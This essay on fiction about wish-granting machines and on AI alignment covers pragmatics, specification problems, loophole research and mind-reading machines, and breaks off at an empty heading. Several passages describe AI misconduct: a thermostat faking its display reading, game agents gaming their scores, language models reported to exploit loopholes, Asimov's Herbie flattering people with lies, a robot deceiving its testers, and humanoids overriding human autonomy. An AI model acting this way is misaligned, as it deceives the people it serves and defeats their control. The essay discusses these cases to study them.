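# Machines that understand what we want: how fiction portrays them, and what people expect of AI

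## What is there to understand when someone asks a machine for something?

Stories about servants that grant wishes are much older than computers. King Midas asks that everything he touches turn to gold. A genie comes out of a lamp and obeys its owner. The Sorcerer's Apprentice sets a broom to fetch water and cannot make it stop. In later fiction, the servants are robots and talking computers, and many people now make requests of AI systems in ordinary sentences and get replies in ordinary sentences. AI safety researchers still use the old stories. In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a briefing for policymakers, Rudner and Toner (2021) cite Midas, the apprentice and the genie as familiar cases in which people get exactly what they wished for, which may not be what they wanted.

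"What they wanted" can mean several things, though, and a machine might grasp some of them and miss others.

### The layers of a request

Suppose a guest in a house that controls its own heating says, "It's cold in here." Her words alone describe the temperature and contain no instruction. A machine that processed only those words could log the remark or agree with it without doing anything about the heating.

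Almost any human host would hear a request to make the room warmer. English speakers often make requests indirectly. *Pragmatics*, a teaching page from the University of Edinburgh, lists "I'm cold", "Can you close the window?" and "Did you forget the window?" among the ways of conveying the same message. The guest's immediate goal, meaning the outcome she wants from the request, is to be comfortable soon. That goal differs from the request when there is more than one way to help. If the curtain hides an open window, closing the window may serve her goal better than turning up the boiler.

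The guest also leaves some limits unstated. A baby is asleep in the next room, and the old pipes bang when the heating comes on at full power. The host pays for the gas. The guest mentions neither fact, yet she would be mortified if the house woke the baby or doubled the bill on her account. Leahy and Siu (2024) use a similar example in *Tell Me What You Want (What You Really, Really Want)*, a study of how people convey goals to robots. Telling someone to fetch an object "without waking the baby" restricts how they may move, and most people who saw the baby would keep to that restriction without being told. Leahy and Siu point out that such shared expectations typically concern how to reach a goal and seldom the goal itself. The request, the goal and the limits together make up the guest's intended meaning, which is what she wants a listener to take from her words, including what she leaves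 out.

A listener could understand everything she means to convey and still miss two more layers. The first is a wish she would never voice and might deny even to herself. She thinks her host is stingy, and part of her would enjoy seeing his gas bill after a week with the heating turned up. The second is her interests, meaning what would actually be good for her. If she is shivering because she has a fever coming on, a thermometer and an early night would do more for her than a warmer room.

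### How listeners recover what a speaker leaves out

*A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kennington, 2026) separates semantics, which deals with what words and sentences mean, from pragmatics, which deals with context and what people convey beyond the words. For example, someone who yells "What are you doing?!?" at a person hammering nails into an expensive coffee table is asking for a reason and also conveying that the hammering is unwelcome.

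The classic account of how hearers manage this comes from the British philosopher Paul Grice. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) observed that conversation is normally a joint effort. Speakers share some purpose, however loose, and each expects the other's remarks to serve it. He called this the cooperative principle, and under it he placed more specific maxims: speakers should give as much information as the purpose needs and no more, say only what they believe and have evidence for, be relevant, and be clear. In one example, a driver standing beside a car says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by answers that there is a garage round the corner. The passer-by doesn't say that the garage is open, but his answer would be irrelevant if he thought it was shut, so the driver can conclude that it is open, or at least may be. Grice called something conveyed in this way an implicature.

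The guest's remark fits the general pattern that Grice gave for working one out:

1. She has said that it is cold.
2. There is no reason to think she has stopped cooperating, so the remark presumably has a point.
3. Telling whoever controls the heating that a room is cold has an obvious point if she wants something done about it, and not much point otherwise.
4. She knows that the listener can see this, and she has done nothing to head off the conclusion.
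5. So she is asking for more warmth.

On Grice's account, a listener draws on five things here: the ordinary meaning of the words and what they refer to, the cooperative principle, the context, background knowledge, and the assumption that both parties have all of this available and know that they do. The sentence itself contains very little of this. A butcher who says the same four words while inspecting his cold store is probably pleased. The guest can also take the request back by adding, "but leave it, I sleep better that way." Speakers can cancel an implicature in this way without contradicting themselves, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) explains.

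A listener cannot always work back from a remark to a single point. Grice allowed that several explanations may fit, that the list of them may be open-ended, and that what the speaker conveys is then equally indefinite. The guest may not mind whether the house turns up the radiator or shuts the window. Grice also admitted that he had framed his maxims for the exchange of information, and that the scheme would need widening to cover talk that directs what other people do. His everyday parallels already involve action. If you are helping someone mend a car and the job needs four screws, you should hand over four, not two or six. Some later theorists, including Wilson and Sperber, argue that the maxims follow from more general principles of relevance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the two accounts as compatible, and presents Grice's as a picture of how a hearer could reason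 in principle, whether or not hearers actually do.

Much of this is easy for people because they have a lot in common. Leahy and Siu observe that a person asked for milk will check the refrigerator, or look for the kitchen if no refrigerator is in sight. A robot needs the links between milk, refrigerator and kitchen in some encoded form. Designers used to supply such links by hand. Language models, the AI systems behind today's chatbots, learn many of them from large amounts of text.

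### Gabriel's list

A machine that understood everything in a request would still need to determine which part of it to act on. Iason Gabriel, then at the AI company DeepMind, took up this question in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). "Alignment" is the field's word for making an AI system's behaviour match what people want or value. Gabriel considered six things the behaviour could be made to match and raised difficulties with each. This report adds the heating examples below.

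| The AI aligns with | In the cold room | A difficulty Gabriel raises |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions: it does what I instruct it to do | Nothing happens, since the guest gave no instruction | Excessive literalism, as in the story of Midas |
| Expressed intentions: it does what I intend it to do | The room warms up quietly and at modest cost | My intention may be irrational, misinformed or harmful |
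| Revealed preferences: it does what my behaviour reveals I prefer | The room goes to 24 degrees, where she has set the dial every other night | Many different goals fit the same behaviour, and people choose things that harm them |
| Informed preferences: it does what I would want if I were rational and informed | The window she has not noticed closes | Rational, informed people can still want to harm themselves or others |
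| Interests: it does what is best for me, objectively speaking | A voice suggests that she take her temperature | Something can be in my interest without my being entitled to it |
| Values: it does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines that | Her comfort counts, and so do the baby's sleep and the host's money | People disagree about which values, and about who should choose them |

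Gabriel chose values, mainly because moral principles can combine the other candidates by letting a person direct the machine within limits that protect everyone else. *Position* (2024), a paper on alignment between humans and AI, reuses Gabriel's list as a table and likewise makes human values the main goal. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) criticizes Gabriel for defining values too vaguely for anyone to build on, which seems fair. It defines them more narrowly, as the criteria people use to make choices, excluding criteria that are only a means to something else.

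Gabriel's list only partly overlaps with the layers of the guest's request. The layers describe what there is for a listener to understand, while Gabriel's six entries are proposals about what a machine should do. His first entry, instructions, has to cover both the guest's words and the request they convey, which are different things. Under expressed intentions he includes both the immediate goal and the unstated limits. He writes that a system that grasped the intention behind a mundane task would know not to destroy property or human life. The goal and the limits are still worth separating, because a machine can get the goal right and the limits badly wrong.

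Gabriel's scheme has no separate category for the guest's grudge. It would count as a revealed preference if it showed in her behaviour, for example if she turned the dial up in this house and never at home, and Gabriel warns that some preferences are malicious. But she may never act on it. Informed preferences and values have no counterpart among the layers, since neither has to be in the guest's head when she speaks. Her informed preference is what she would want if she knew about the window, and the baby's claim to a night's sleep does not depend on her caring about it.

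AI companies now have to make such choices in writing. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, distinguishes helpfulness from "naive instruction-following or pleasing the user" and ties it to care for people's "deep interests and intentions". Interests and intentions are two of Gabriel's candidates. Anthropic also ranks safety and ethics above helpfulness, which adds a third, values. The company concedes that training is difficult and that Claude might not always behave as the document describes.

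### The specification problem

The specification problem is the difficulty of giving a machine an objective that captures what its makers or users want. An objective is what designers build or train a machine to bring about, even if they had something else in mind. Rudner and Toner distinguish three levels: what the designer wants (the ideal specification), what the designer actually puts into the system (the design specification), and what the system then does (the revealed specification). For the house, the ideal is something like comfortable people at a reasonable cost. That is hard to write as a formula, so the designer settles for a proxy, a measurable stand-in, such as a reading of 20 degrees on the sensor in the hall. The house meets this objective by warming the hall, but the guest behind a closed bedroom door is still cold. Real systems have failed in the same way. Gabriel cites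 an artificial agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners by maximising its score. It went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

### Inferring a goal, having it, and achieving it

To serve the guest well, a machine has to work out what she wants, have that as its own objective, and be able to bring it about. People treat these three capacities as one, perhaps because a good human host has all of them, so they easily go from "it understands what I want" to "it will do what I want". The word "intelligent" makes that inference easier. Gabriel, borrowing from Legg and Hutter, takes intelligence to be "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". On that definition, a highly intelligent machine is good at achieving goals, but those goals need not be the guest's.

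The first capacity is goal inference, which means working out what someone wants from their words, behaviour and situation. A machine can have it without the other two. Suppose the owner has set the heating system to keep the bill low. The system correctly predicts from its records of earlier guests that this one wants the room at 21 degrees, and that she will stop complaining if the wall display reads 21. So it changes the display instead of heating the room. It has inferred her goal about as well as a friend could, but it used the inference to keep the bill low.

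Suppose a designer makes the guest's warmth a system's explicit objective, but gives the system no microphone and a boiler too small for January. Everything the system does serves that objective, but it did not infer the objective from anything she said or did, and it cannot keep her warm.

Or suppose the house has an enormous boiler on a plain timer. The boiler could heat the bedroom to 21 degrees in ten minutes, and would do so tonight if somebody happened to have set the timer for ten o'clock. The equipment doesn't detect what the guest wants, and the timer doesn't regulate her comfort.

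The distinction people most need to make is between inferring what someone wants and adopting it as a goal, and human beings can also do one without the other. Grice remarked that cooperation requires only a common immediate aim: two people may mend a car together while each plans to drive off in it and leave the other stranded. Economists study a related difficulty, the principal–agent problem, in which one person delegates a task to another. Rudner and Toner, who compare it with the specification of machines, write that the agent's "understanding or incentives may diverge from the principal's". Explaining the task again may help if the agent has misunderstood it, but an agent with other incentives may have understood it the first time. Researchers disagree about whether a sufficiently intelligent machine would be free of the second problem, and about how much it would help to be free of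 the first.

Stories about obliging machines and spirits differ in what the servant responds to. In some, it obeys only the words of the request. In others, it reads the person's mind, including any grudges. In a third kind, it infers what the person wants from ordinary evidence, as a host might guess that a guest who has kept her coat on indoors is cold.

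## What goes wrong in stories where a wish is obeyed to the letter?

When a servant in a story obeys only the words of a request, the trouble usually comes from something the speaker left out. The guest in the cold room never mentioned the sleeping baby, and a human host would not have needed her to. In each of the four stories below, someone leaves out something equally ordinary. The servants have different reasons for not filling in what was left out, and anyone drawing lessons about machines from the stories has to distinguish between those reasons.

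### Four requests

Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" is the simplest case. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, retells it in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), his short book on machines and religion. A sorcerer goes out and leaves his apprentice to fill a barrel with water. The lazy boy remembers part of his master's incantation and uses it to make a broom fetch the water, which it does promptly and well. When the barrel overflows, the boy can't remember the words that stop the broom, and he is close to drowning when the sorcerer comes home, halts it and scolds him. The boy wanted the barrel filled to the brim and no further, but he never said so, and one would hardly think of saying so to a person.

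Wiener also retells W. W. Jacobs's horror story "The Monkey's Paw" (1902). A sergeant-major back from India shows a working family a dried paw that grants three wishes to each of three owners. The father wishes for £200. Soon afterwards, a visitor from the factory where his son works tells the parents that their son has died in an accident. He offers them £200 as a consolation, without admitting that the company was responsible. The parents wanted the money only if getting it didn't mean losing their son, a condition so obvious that it sounds odd when stated. Their second wish has the same flaw, because they ask for him back without saying in what state. In Wiener's telling, a ghost knocks at the door that night, and they use the third wish to send it away.

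In Isaac Asimov's "Little Lost Robot" (1947), a physicist at a research station in space loses his temper with a robot that has interrupted him, swears at it and tells it to go and lose itself. The robot hides among sixty-two others that look the same and claims to be one of them. The physicist only wanted it out of his sight for a while and assumed that people would still be able to find it. They badly need to, because its makers have weakened the rule that stops Asimov's robots from letting humans come to harm. When the robot psychologist Susan Calvin sets tests to expose it, the robot works out their purpose and persuades the others to behave in ways that cover for it.

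Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" appeared in the same year. An inventor who wants to end war builds humanoid machines and directs them to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. The machines spread from planet to planet and carry out the directive by watching everything people do, stopping whatever might be dangerous, and operating on the brains of those who resist. The inventor wanted people to be safe but also to keep running their own lives. He left the second wish out of the directive, presumably because people who have always had that freedom don't think to list it.

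### Malice, indifference and excess of zeal

A malicious granter knows what the person wants and means harm anyway. The clearest example is a tale from the *Thousand Nights and a Night* in which King Solomon has shut a jinni in a jar. At first the jinni intends to reward whoever frees it, but after ages of waiting it decides to kill its rescuer. The fisherman who opens the jar survives by appealing to the jinni's vanity. He gets it to show how so great a being could fit into so small a jar, then puts the lid back on. Wiener counts this among tales of literal-minded magic, which seems a mistake, since the jinni misreads nothing and the fisherman never gets to make a wish. Careful wording does not protect a wisher from a malicious granter, because each added condition gives it one more thing to twist.

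The broom is an indifferent mechanism. It has no representation of the apprentice's purpose, so it can neither respect that purpose nor spite it. In this case, better wording, such as "until the butt is full", would have been enough, and so would a reliable way to stop the broom. The Outcome Pump, from a later thought experiment by Eliezer Yudkowsky about a purely mechanical wish-granter, is another indifferent mechanism.

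Williamson's humanoids are over-zealous servants that pursue their inventor's real goal far beyond the point where he would have stopped. In an epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel *True Names*, Marvin Minsky (1984) cites them as an example of machines with "allegedly benevolent" goals, along with the computer in the novel *Colossus*, which decides on its own to save humanity from an enemy that nobody had suspected. Insisting harder on the goal makes such a servant worse. People would need the power to refuse its help, but the humanoids treat refusal as another danger to guard against.

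The monkey's paw is harder to classify. Wiener reads it as indifferent, so that someone who asks for £200 and sets no condition about his son will get £200 whether the son lives or dies. But in Wiener's own retelling, an Indian holy man gave the paw its power to prove the folly of defying fate, which sounds more like a granter with a lesson to teach. The son's death also suggests this, because a family could get £200 in many ways and very few of them involve a son dying, so a mechanism that merely ignored the son would nearly always leave him unharmed.

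The objection is weaker against a mechanism that searches hard for the best route by some measure. It will sacrifice anything the measure leaves out for a slightly better score. If the measure were speed, and killing the son made the £200 arrive a day sooner, he would die every time. So indifference can produce results that look like malice, but only when combined with a strong search. The paw shows no sign of searching, so Wiener's engineering examples support his case better than the paw does.

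Asimov's robot takes an order literally and then defends that reading ingeniously. Calvin thinks it has come to believe it is superior to people and wants to prove it by not getting caught. If she is right, the robot understood what the physicist meant and kept to his literal words because they suited it.

### Wiener's warning about automatic machines

Wiener used these tales in a lecture to scientists in Chicago in December 1959. The journal *Science* published a version the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He argued against the comforting idea that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, so people can always step in and change its course.

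Wiener's counterexample was a program that played checkers. A simple game-playing machine gives weights to factors such as pieces won, mobility and command of the board, adds them up for each legal move, and plays the move with the highest total. A learning machine also periodically reviews its past games, works out which weights would have fitted the wins better than the losses, and continues with the new weights. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, such machines could beat the people who had programmed them. The programmer had supplied the list of factors, but nobody had written down the strategy that beat him.

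Wiener allowed that people might in principle come to understand any machine's behaviour eventually, but he worried that they would do so too late. Human control works by feedback, in which we act, see what happens, and correct. That takes information as well as a means of acting. Wiener's example was a patient with locomotor ataxia, who may have good muscles and still be unable to stand because he can no longer sense his body's position. The operator of a very fast machine could similarly have a working switch but not know, until too late, that it was time to use it.

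Wiener used the apprentice's broom and a bottle factory as examples. If the apprentice had needed to look up the stopping spell in his master's library, he might have drowned before he found it. If someone programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity, unsaleable bottles may bankrupt the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. These cases are less alike than Wiener made them sound. The apprentice can see the water rising and only needs a way to stop it. The owner could stop the factory on any day of those six months but doesn't know that he should, so a better off switch wouldn't save him.

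Wiener concluded that if people can't interfere efficiently once a machine has started, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they "really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". AI researchers would now call this the specification problem. He also wrote that slaveholders wanted a slave to be both clever enough to help and wholly subservient, and that the two don't go together. Clever Greek slaves must often have dominated the Roman masters they were supposed to obey. Wiener expected the same difficulty with machines as they became more capable.

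In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener wrote that the danger of magic seems to be that it is "singularly literal-minded", and he expected automatic machines to be the same, especially those that learn. His main example was a machine that decides when to launch atomic weapons. Nobody had any experience of a war in which both sides used them, so the machine would have to be trained on a war game with some conventional definition of victory. It would then pursue that victory even if it meant the extermination of its own side, unless the programmer had written survival into the rules. Wiener predicted that many of the people programming such a game would "ask for the £200" and forget to mention the son, as the father does in "The Monkey's Paw".

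Wiener also explained in the book why this seldom happens when people pursue their own wishes. They get what they want in stages, compare each stage with what they expected, and turn back if it looks wrong, so they can start with a vague aim and improve it on the way. If nobody can inspect a machine until it has finished, its designer has to foresee everything at the outset. Wiener said he would hate to ride in the first trial of a self-steering car unless it had a handle he could use to take over. He thought less of "failsafe" designs, such as a pump built to empty itself instead of bursting, because they help only with dangers somebody has already recognized.

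The part of Wiener's argument about speed and feedback doesn't depend on the analogy with magic. It applies to any fast process that people check too rarely, however well or badly the machine understands them. The part about literal-mindedness depends more on the machines Wiener knew. A checkers program, for example, had only a rule for winning to guide it. Wiener thought the brain's chief advantage over computers "of the present day" was its ability to handle vague ideas, which a computer would have to reject as formless. Language models routinely accept vague requests, so his analogy between machines and literal-minded magic doesn't apply to them without qualification.

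### Minsky and the unclear wish

Wiener assumed that the parents in "The Monkey's Paw" knew what they wanted but didn't say all of it. Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, doubted that people usually know what they want that clearly. In his 1984 epilogue, he predicted that something easier would replace programming as it was then practiced. Users would express what they wanted in words, gestures or examples, and large "intention-understanding programs" would write the code. He welcomed this but also saw serious risks in it.

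One risk Minsky described also appears in Wiener's fables. The wider the choice of methods people leave to a servant, the more room it has to misinterpret their goals without their noticing, "perhaps even maliciously". Minsky cited Faust, the sorcerer's apprentice and the monkey's paw as examples, and did not try to separate malice from misunderstanding.

Another was self-deception. Minsky wrote that people are always tempted to tell themselves they know what they would like to happen and just can't express it clearly enough. That assumes they have a single, unmixed wish to express. Minsky thought that people's wishes are mixed, and that working out what to ask for partly means deciding what to want.

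Someone who finds it hard to know what they want will be tempted to let the machine decide that too. Minsky joked that if a genie offered you three wishes, your first would be to ask it what you want most. He thought people would build self-improving machines partly to save themselves the effort of working out their own desires. Even slight carelessness in the design might then put the machines' goals ahead of ours.

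Adding conditions to a wish (no deaths, no stolen money, stop at the brim), as people are usually advised to do, protects only what the wisher knows he cares about. Williamson's inventor might have spent another year on his directive without thinking to add that people like to do things for themselves. Minsky's temptation, to ask a machine what we want most, also involves something other than literal obedience, since the machine would have to be able to tell what we want.

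### Why literal obedience looks like bad faith

If a guest says that it is cold and her host replies "So it is" and goes on reading, he will seem to be refusing to cooperate rather than having trouble with English. Under Grice's cooperative principle, people expect a listener to look for the point of a remark and not stop at the words. Psychologists have studied the deliberate form of this, called loophole behaviour, in which someone knowingly chooses a possible but unintended reading of a request because it suits them. The paper *Loopholes* opens with a case from Petrograd in 1917, when officers ordered Cossack cavalry to block a march of several thousand mill-workers. The Cossacks lined up their horses as ordered, then stayed still while the marchers ducked under the horses.

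Exploiting a loophole on purpose takes a good deal of understanding. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) lists four requirements, drawn from research on people. The listener must represent his own goals, infer the other person's, recognize that the two conflict, and notice that the instruction is ambiguous. Bridgers, Schulz and Ullman (2021), in *Loopholes, a Window into Value Alignment and the Learning of Meaning*, proposed an order for these steps. The listener first works out what the speaker wants, as any cooperative listener would. If he expects a poor result for himself from going along with it, he returns to the other possible readings, weighs them by how useful they would be to him, and acts as if the speaker had meant one of those. This was a plan for a formal model that they had not yet tested, but if it is right, a person who exploits a loophole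 has already understood the request.

To find out how common the behaviour is, Bridgers and colleagues surveyed 260 parents in the United States. The parents read a definition with examples and classified two practice stories, which more than 90% of them got right. They then reported on each of their children, 425 in all, aged 3 to 18. They said 60% of the children found loopholes, 45% currently and 15% in the past. On average, they said the behaviour started between ages five and six, peaked at seven to eight, and declined at nine to ten. One child, told to do some reading, read a sentence. Another, told to stop jumping on "that couch", moved to a different couch.

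Bridgers and colleagues acknowledged that parents' memories are an unreliable guide to when a behavior began. Some parents said that their child had begun at two, but the researchers thought it more likely that those children had honestly misunderstood.

The researchers also tested how people expect parents to react to loopholes. From the parents' anecdotes, they wrote nine stories in which a parent asks a child for something, each with three possible endings. For example, a child told to put down a tablet might put it down, refuse, or lay it on the table and keep watching. Fifty-five adults each read nine stories, three with each type of ending, and rated from 0 to 3 how much trouble the child would be in, how upset the parent would be, and how funny the parent would find it. Participants expected a child who used a loophole to be in about two-thirds of a point less trouble than one who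 openly refused, and the parent to be less upset by about the same amount. They also expected parents to find loopholes funnier than either obedience or refusal.

In a pilot version with 20 children aged four to ten, the children also expected less trouble for a loophole than for a refusal. The gap looked wider among the older children, but with so few participants that difference could have been chance. The children's explanations are more useful here than their ratings. One nine-year-old considered a boy who had to stop playing on his Xbox and picked up a PlayStation instead. The child said the boy would be in no trouble if he had been confused, and in a little trouble if he did it deliberately. The child evidently understood that the same act could come from a misunderstanding or a dodge, and that the difference mattered for blame.

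*Learning Loopholes* (2025) extends this work to four studies with 733 participants. Like the earlier work, it finds that loophole behaviour starts at around five to six, and that children aged four to ten expect less trouble for loopholes than for disobedience. In a new finding, children aged five to ten predicted that other children would be more likely to look for a loophole when their goals conflicted with the request. The children also got better at inventing loopholes with age, which is new too. The agreement on age of onset is weaker evidence than it seems, because both findings probably come from the same parent survey. Scientific American's *Let Kids Be ‘Little Lawyers’* describes the newer work's survey as one of 260 American parents, the same number as in 2021.

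People who exploit loopholes are not always judged leniently. In *Skirting the Sacred*, Parece, Bridgers and colleagues (2023) gave 360 adults short stories in which one adult makes a request of another. Half read stories with no moral stakes, such as one in which a man whose housemate has just forbidden bouncing balls in the kitchen starts bouncing his basketball in the living room. The other half read stories that involved a moral wrong, such as one in which a man takes a parcel from a neighbour's porch. When his friend says, "Put that package back," he puts it back and takes a different one.

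In the neutral stories, participants again rated the loophole as causing less trouble and less upset than refusal, by a little over one point on an eleven-point scale for each. They also found it funnier. In the moral stories, the differences in trouble and upset shrank to about 0.3 of a point, too small to distinguish from zero, and participants no longer found the loophole funnier. Parece and colleagues had suspected that people might even judge a loophole worse than refusal, so they asked another 150 people directly which would cause more trouble. Most still picked refusal. The regression coefficients imply that participants picked the loophole about 15% of the time in neutral stories and about 32% of the time in moral ones.

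It is unclear why morality matters so much. Parece and colleagues reject the obvious explanation, that a neutral loophole leaves room to plead confusion, because hardly anyone would believe that plea in their neutral stories either. For example, when a mother shouts "put some headphones on!" and her teenager puts them on his head but leaves the music blaring from the speakers, he has obviously understood her.

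### How far the inference carries over to machines

The teenager's behaviour fits his mother's words, defeats her purpose, and suits him, so onlookers conclude that he understood her and dodged the request. The conclusion is reasonable because they already know that teenagers understand requests like this one, have wishes that conflict with their parents', and get into trouble if they refuse outright. Without that background, the same behaviour would be very weak evidence that he understood. When a broom floods a house, its behaviour also fits the words and defeats the purpose, but no one should conclude that it understood the purpose and ignored it.

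Bridgers and colleagues applied this reasoning to the two-year-olds in their survey. The parents must have seen something that looked like loophole behaviour, or they wouldn't have reported it, but the researchers doubted that children so young were capable of it and thought honest misunderstanding more likely. The same caution applies to an unfamiliar machine, because we can't tell from its behaviour alone whether it is like the ten-year-old or the toddler, or understands less than either.

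Every character in the stories used in these experiments was human. Participants rated trouble, upset and amusement, and Bridgers and colleagues neither told them what the child intended nor asked them about it. So the results can't show whether people would credit a literal-minded robot with understanding, find it funny, or blame it as they blame the man with the parcel. Someone could run the same stories with a household robot in the listener's place and ask participants whether it had understood. For now, it is a plausible guess that people treat a machine's literalness as they treat a person's.

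Bridgers and colleagues wrote in 2021 that current machines no more misunderstand on purpose than a bridge is lazy when it falls down. *Loopholes* repeats the comparison and adds that some errors give people the impression that a machine is "cheating". In one of the 2021 examples, for instance, a learning algorithm found a way to avoid the penalty for losing a game by deleting the game. A person who did that would be cheating, but the algorithm needed only a score and some way of raising it, and could have done this without any representation of what its designers wanted.

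In *Loopholes*, participants expected people to exploit a loophole mainly when their goals conflicted with those of the person making the request and refusing would have had bad consequences. This suggests checking when a system takes requests literally. A system that does so whether or not it gains looks like the broom, while one that reads ordinary requests sensibly and turns literal only when it gains looks more like the teenager. The check is not conclusive, because the game-deleting algorithm also did whatever was to its advantage. Telling the two apart would take independent evidence that the system had identified the intended meaning before departing from it, for instance by stating it correctly when asked or acting on it when nothing was at stake. There is no such evidence for brooms or checkers programs, but *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* reports that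 some language models can recognize an ambiguity and exploit it.

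## What goes wrong in stories where the machine can read minds?

The broom and the monkey's paw do harm because the people who use them leave something unsaid. Several well-known stories are about machines that can read thoughts and so don't depend on what people say, but most of these stories still end badly. The machine usually picks up something that is really in a person's mind. But a mind holds many things at once, including fears, grudges, daydreams and moods, and the machine has to treat one of them as the wish.

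### Telling people what they want to hear

In "Liar!", a 1941 story reprinted in *I, Robot* (Asimov, 1950), a robot manufacturer accidentally produces a mind-reading robot called Herbie. Like Asimov's other robots, Herbie must follow the First Law, which forbids it to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. Herbie can see disappointment and humiliation directly, so it counts them as harm and gives each person whatever answer will hurt least at that moment.

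Susan Calvin, the robot psychologist from "Little Lost Robot", is secretly in love with a younger colleague, Milton Ashe. Herbie tells her that Ashe loves her too, and that the pretty woman who visited him at the plant is only his cousin. Calvin starts wearing make-up. Peter Bogert, a mathematician, hopes to replace the ageing director, Lanning. Herbie tells him that Lanning has already resigned and that Bogert is next in line. It also tells Bogert that he is the better mathematician and that it sees no mistake in his work. Lanning thinks Bogert's work is wrong, and Herbie gives him a calculation that supports his view.

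The lies last only until these people talk to one another. Ashe tells Calvin that he is about to marry the supposed cousin. Bogert insults Lanning to his face, and the two men ask Herbie which of them is right. When Lanning asks whether he has resigned, Herbie says nothing, because either answer would hurt one of them. By now Calvin has worked out the reason for Herbie's behavior, and she uses it against Herbie. The men want to know what went wrong when the company built Herbie. Not finding out would hurt them, but learning it from a machine would hurt their pride. Calvin repeats this dilemma until Herbie breaks down for good.

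Herbie knows that Calvin wants Ashe to love her and that he doesn't, but it can't make him. The truth, or at least silence, would be better for her, but Herbie serves only how she feels while she is listening to its answer. AI researchers call a similar tendency in chatbots sycophancy. The website Asimov Reviews asks how a robot could know what is truly harmful, or balance short-term needs against long-term ones. Herbie doesn't try to balance them. When the truth about Ashe comes out, it tells Calvin that she is dreaming, and she accuses it of trying to drive her mad.

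Asimov Reviews also raises the question of whether an ordinary robot would have told the same lie if Calvin had simply told it about her unrequited love. It presumably would have, if it also counted hurt feelings as harm. Herbie learns through telepathy where people are vulnerable, but it lies because its objective is to prevent distress. A telepathic robot that cared about how Calvin's life went over the following year could have used the same knowledge to keep quiet.

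Even Herbie doesn't fully understand the minds it reads. It tells Calvin that human minds are very complicated and have little in common with its own, so it reads novels, mostly sentimental ones, to make sense of people's thoughts. Its assurance that Ashe "looks deeper than the skin" could have come from one of those novels. A machine with complete access to someone's thoughts would still have to work out how they fit together and which ones the person would act on.

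### Impulses that people disown

The film *Forbidden Planet* (1956) is set on a planet whose former inhabitants, the Krell, built a 20-mile-wide machine that turns thoughts into matter. The Krell had become peaceful, but the machine also acted on the hatred in their unconscious minds and wiped them out. About twenty years before the film begins, a party of human colonists arrived and voted to go home. An invisible creature tore them apart, sparing only a scholar named Morbius, who had wanted to stay, and his wife. When a new ship lands and its officers take an interest in his daughter, Altaira, the killings start again. In one attack, the creature appears while Morbius sleeps and vanishes when he wakes.

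The machine carries out a wish that Morbius would never voice and doesn't know he has. When the ship's captain explains this to him, he calls the captain insane. Once he accepts it and can consider what the machine has been doing on his behalf, he rejects it. He calls the creature his "evil self", steps into its path and renounces it, and it strikes him down and disappears.

Stein's *Forbidden Planet*, a 2010 psychoanalytic essay that shares the film's title, gives reasons to doubt that the machine revealed what Morbius really wanted. The film's characters blame the id, Freud's term for the primitive drives, as though nothing else were unconscious. Stein argues that much else is, and that the monster serves Morbius's conscience as well as his rage. On this reading, Morbius shares the officers' attraction to his daughter without admitting it, and attacks them as he would attack himself. The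 evidence is thin, consisting of hints such as his indulgent smile as he watches her flirt, and Stein grants that the film never shows the attraction directly.

A wish isn't more truly someone's own because it is hidden, and this holds with or without the theory about incest. Morbius is jealous and has a hidden wish to kill, but he also openly loves his daughter, fears the creature and is horrified by the deaths.

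The film also has a much safer machine, Robby the Robot, which takes spoken orders. To show the visitors that Robby is harmless, Morbius tells it to shoot the captain. Its circuits sizzle and it can't comply, because Morbius has built in an inhibition against harming rational beings. The Krell machine has no such inhibition, and taking spoken orders wouldn't have given it one. Spoken instructions can also fail in the film. When Morbius tells Altaira to stay away from the ship, she points out that he didn't say how far away, which is a clear example of loophole behaviour.

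In Andrei Tarkovsky's film *Stalker* (1979), visitors believe that a certain Room grants a person's innermost wish, regardless of what they ask for aloud. The Room is in a ruined building inside the Zone, a guarded area where the ordinary laws of nature seem not to hold, and nobody in the film knows how the Room works or whether it does. Although it is not a machine, its visitors believe it does what a perfect mind-reading machine would do. Since the Room has no known mechanism that could break down or misread anyone, the characters have to look for the danger in the wish itself.

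A guide takes two men, known as the Writer and the Professor, to the Room. On the way they hear about an earlier guide, Porcupine, whose brother died in the Zone. Porcupine went to the Room, became rich soon afterwards and hanged himself. The Writer thinks Porcupine begged for his brother's life, but the Room gave him money because that was what he most deeply wanted. If he is right, Porcupine worded his wish correctly, unlike the parents in "The Monkey's Paw", but the wording made no difference. The film never shows the Room granting a wish, so this is only a guess, but the Writer takes it seriously enough to stay outside.

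Even if the Writer is right, it doesn't follow that Porcupine cared more about money than about his brother. Someone can crave money constantly, and more strongly than he feels anything else, and still give up every penny without hesitation to bring his brother back. The Room, as the Writer describes it, responds to how strongly a person feels a desire, not to which desire he would choose to act on.

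The film is based on *Roadside Picnic*, a 1972 novel by the brothers Arkady and Boris Strugatsky. Instead of the Room, the novel has a Golden Sphere, which alien visitors left behind and which may or may not be a machine. Redrick Schuhart reaches it by letting a young man walk into the deadly trap that guards it. He can't put his own wish into words, so he asks the Sphere to look into his soul and work out what he wants, since he is sure that it can't be anything bad. In the end he borrows the dead man's wish, happiness for everybody. His plea to the Sphere is close to the first wish in Minsky's joke about the genie, and he makes it minutes after sending someone to his death. The novel ends before the reader learns how the Sphere responds.

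### One person's wish against another's

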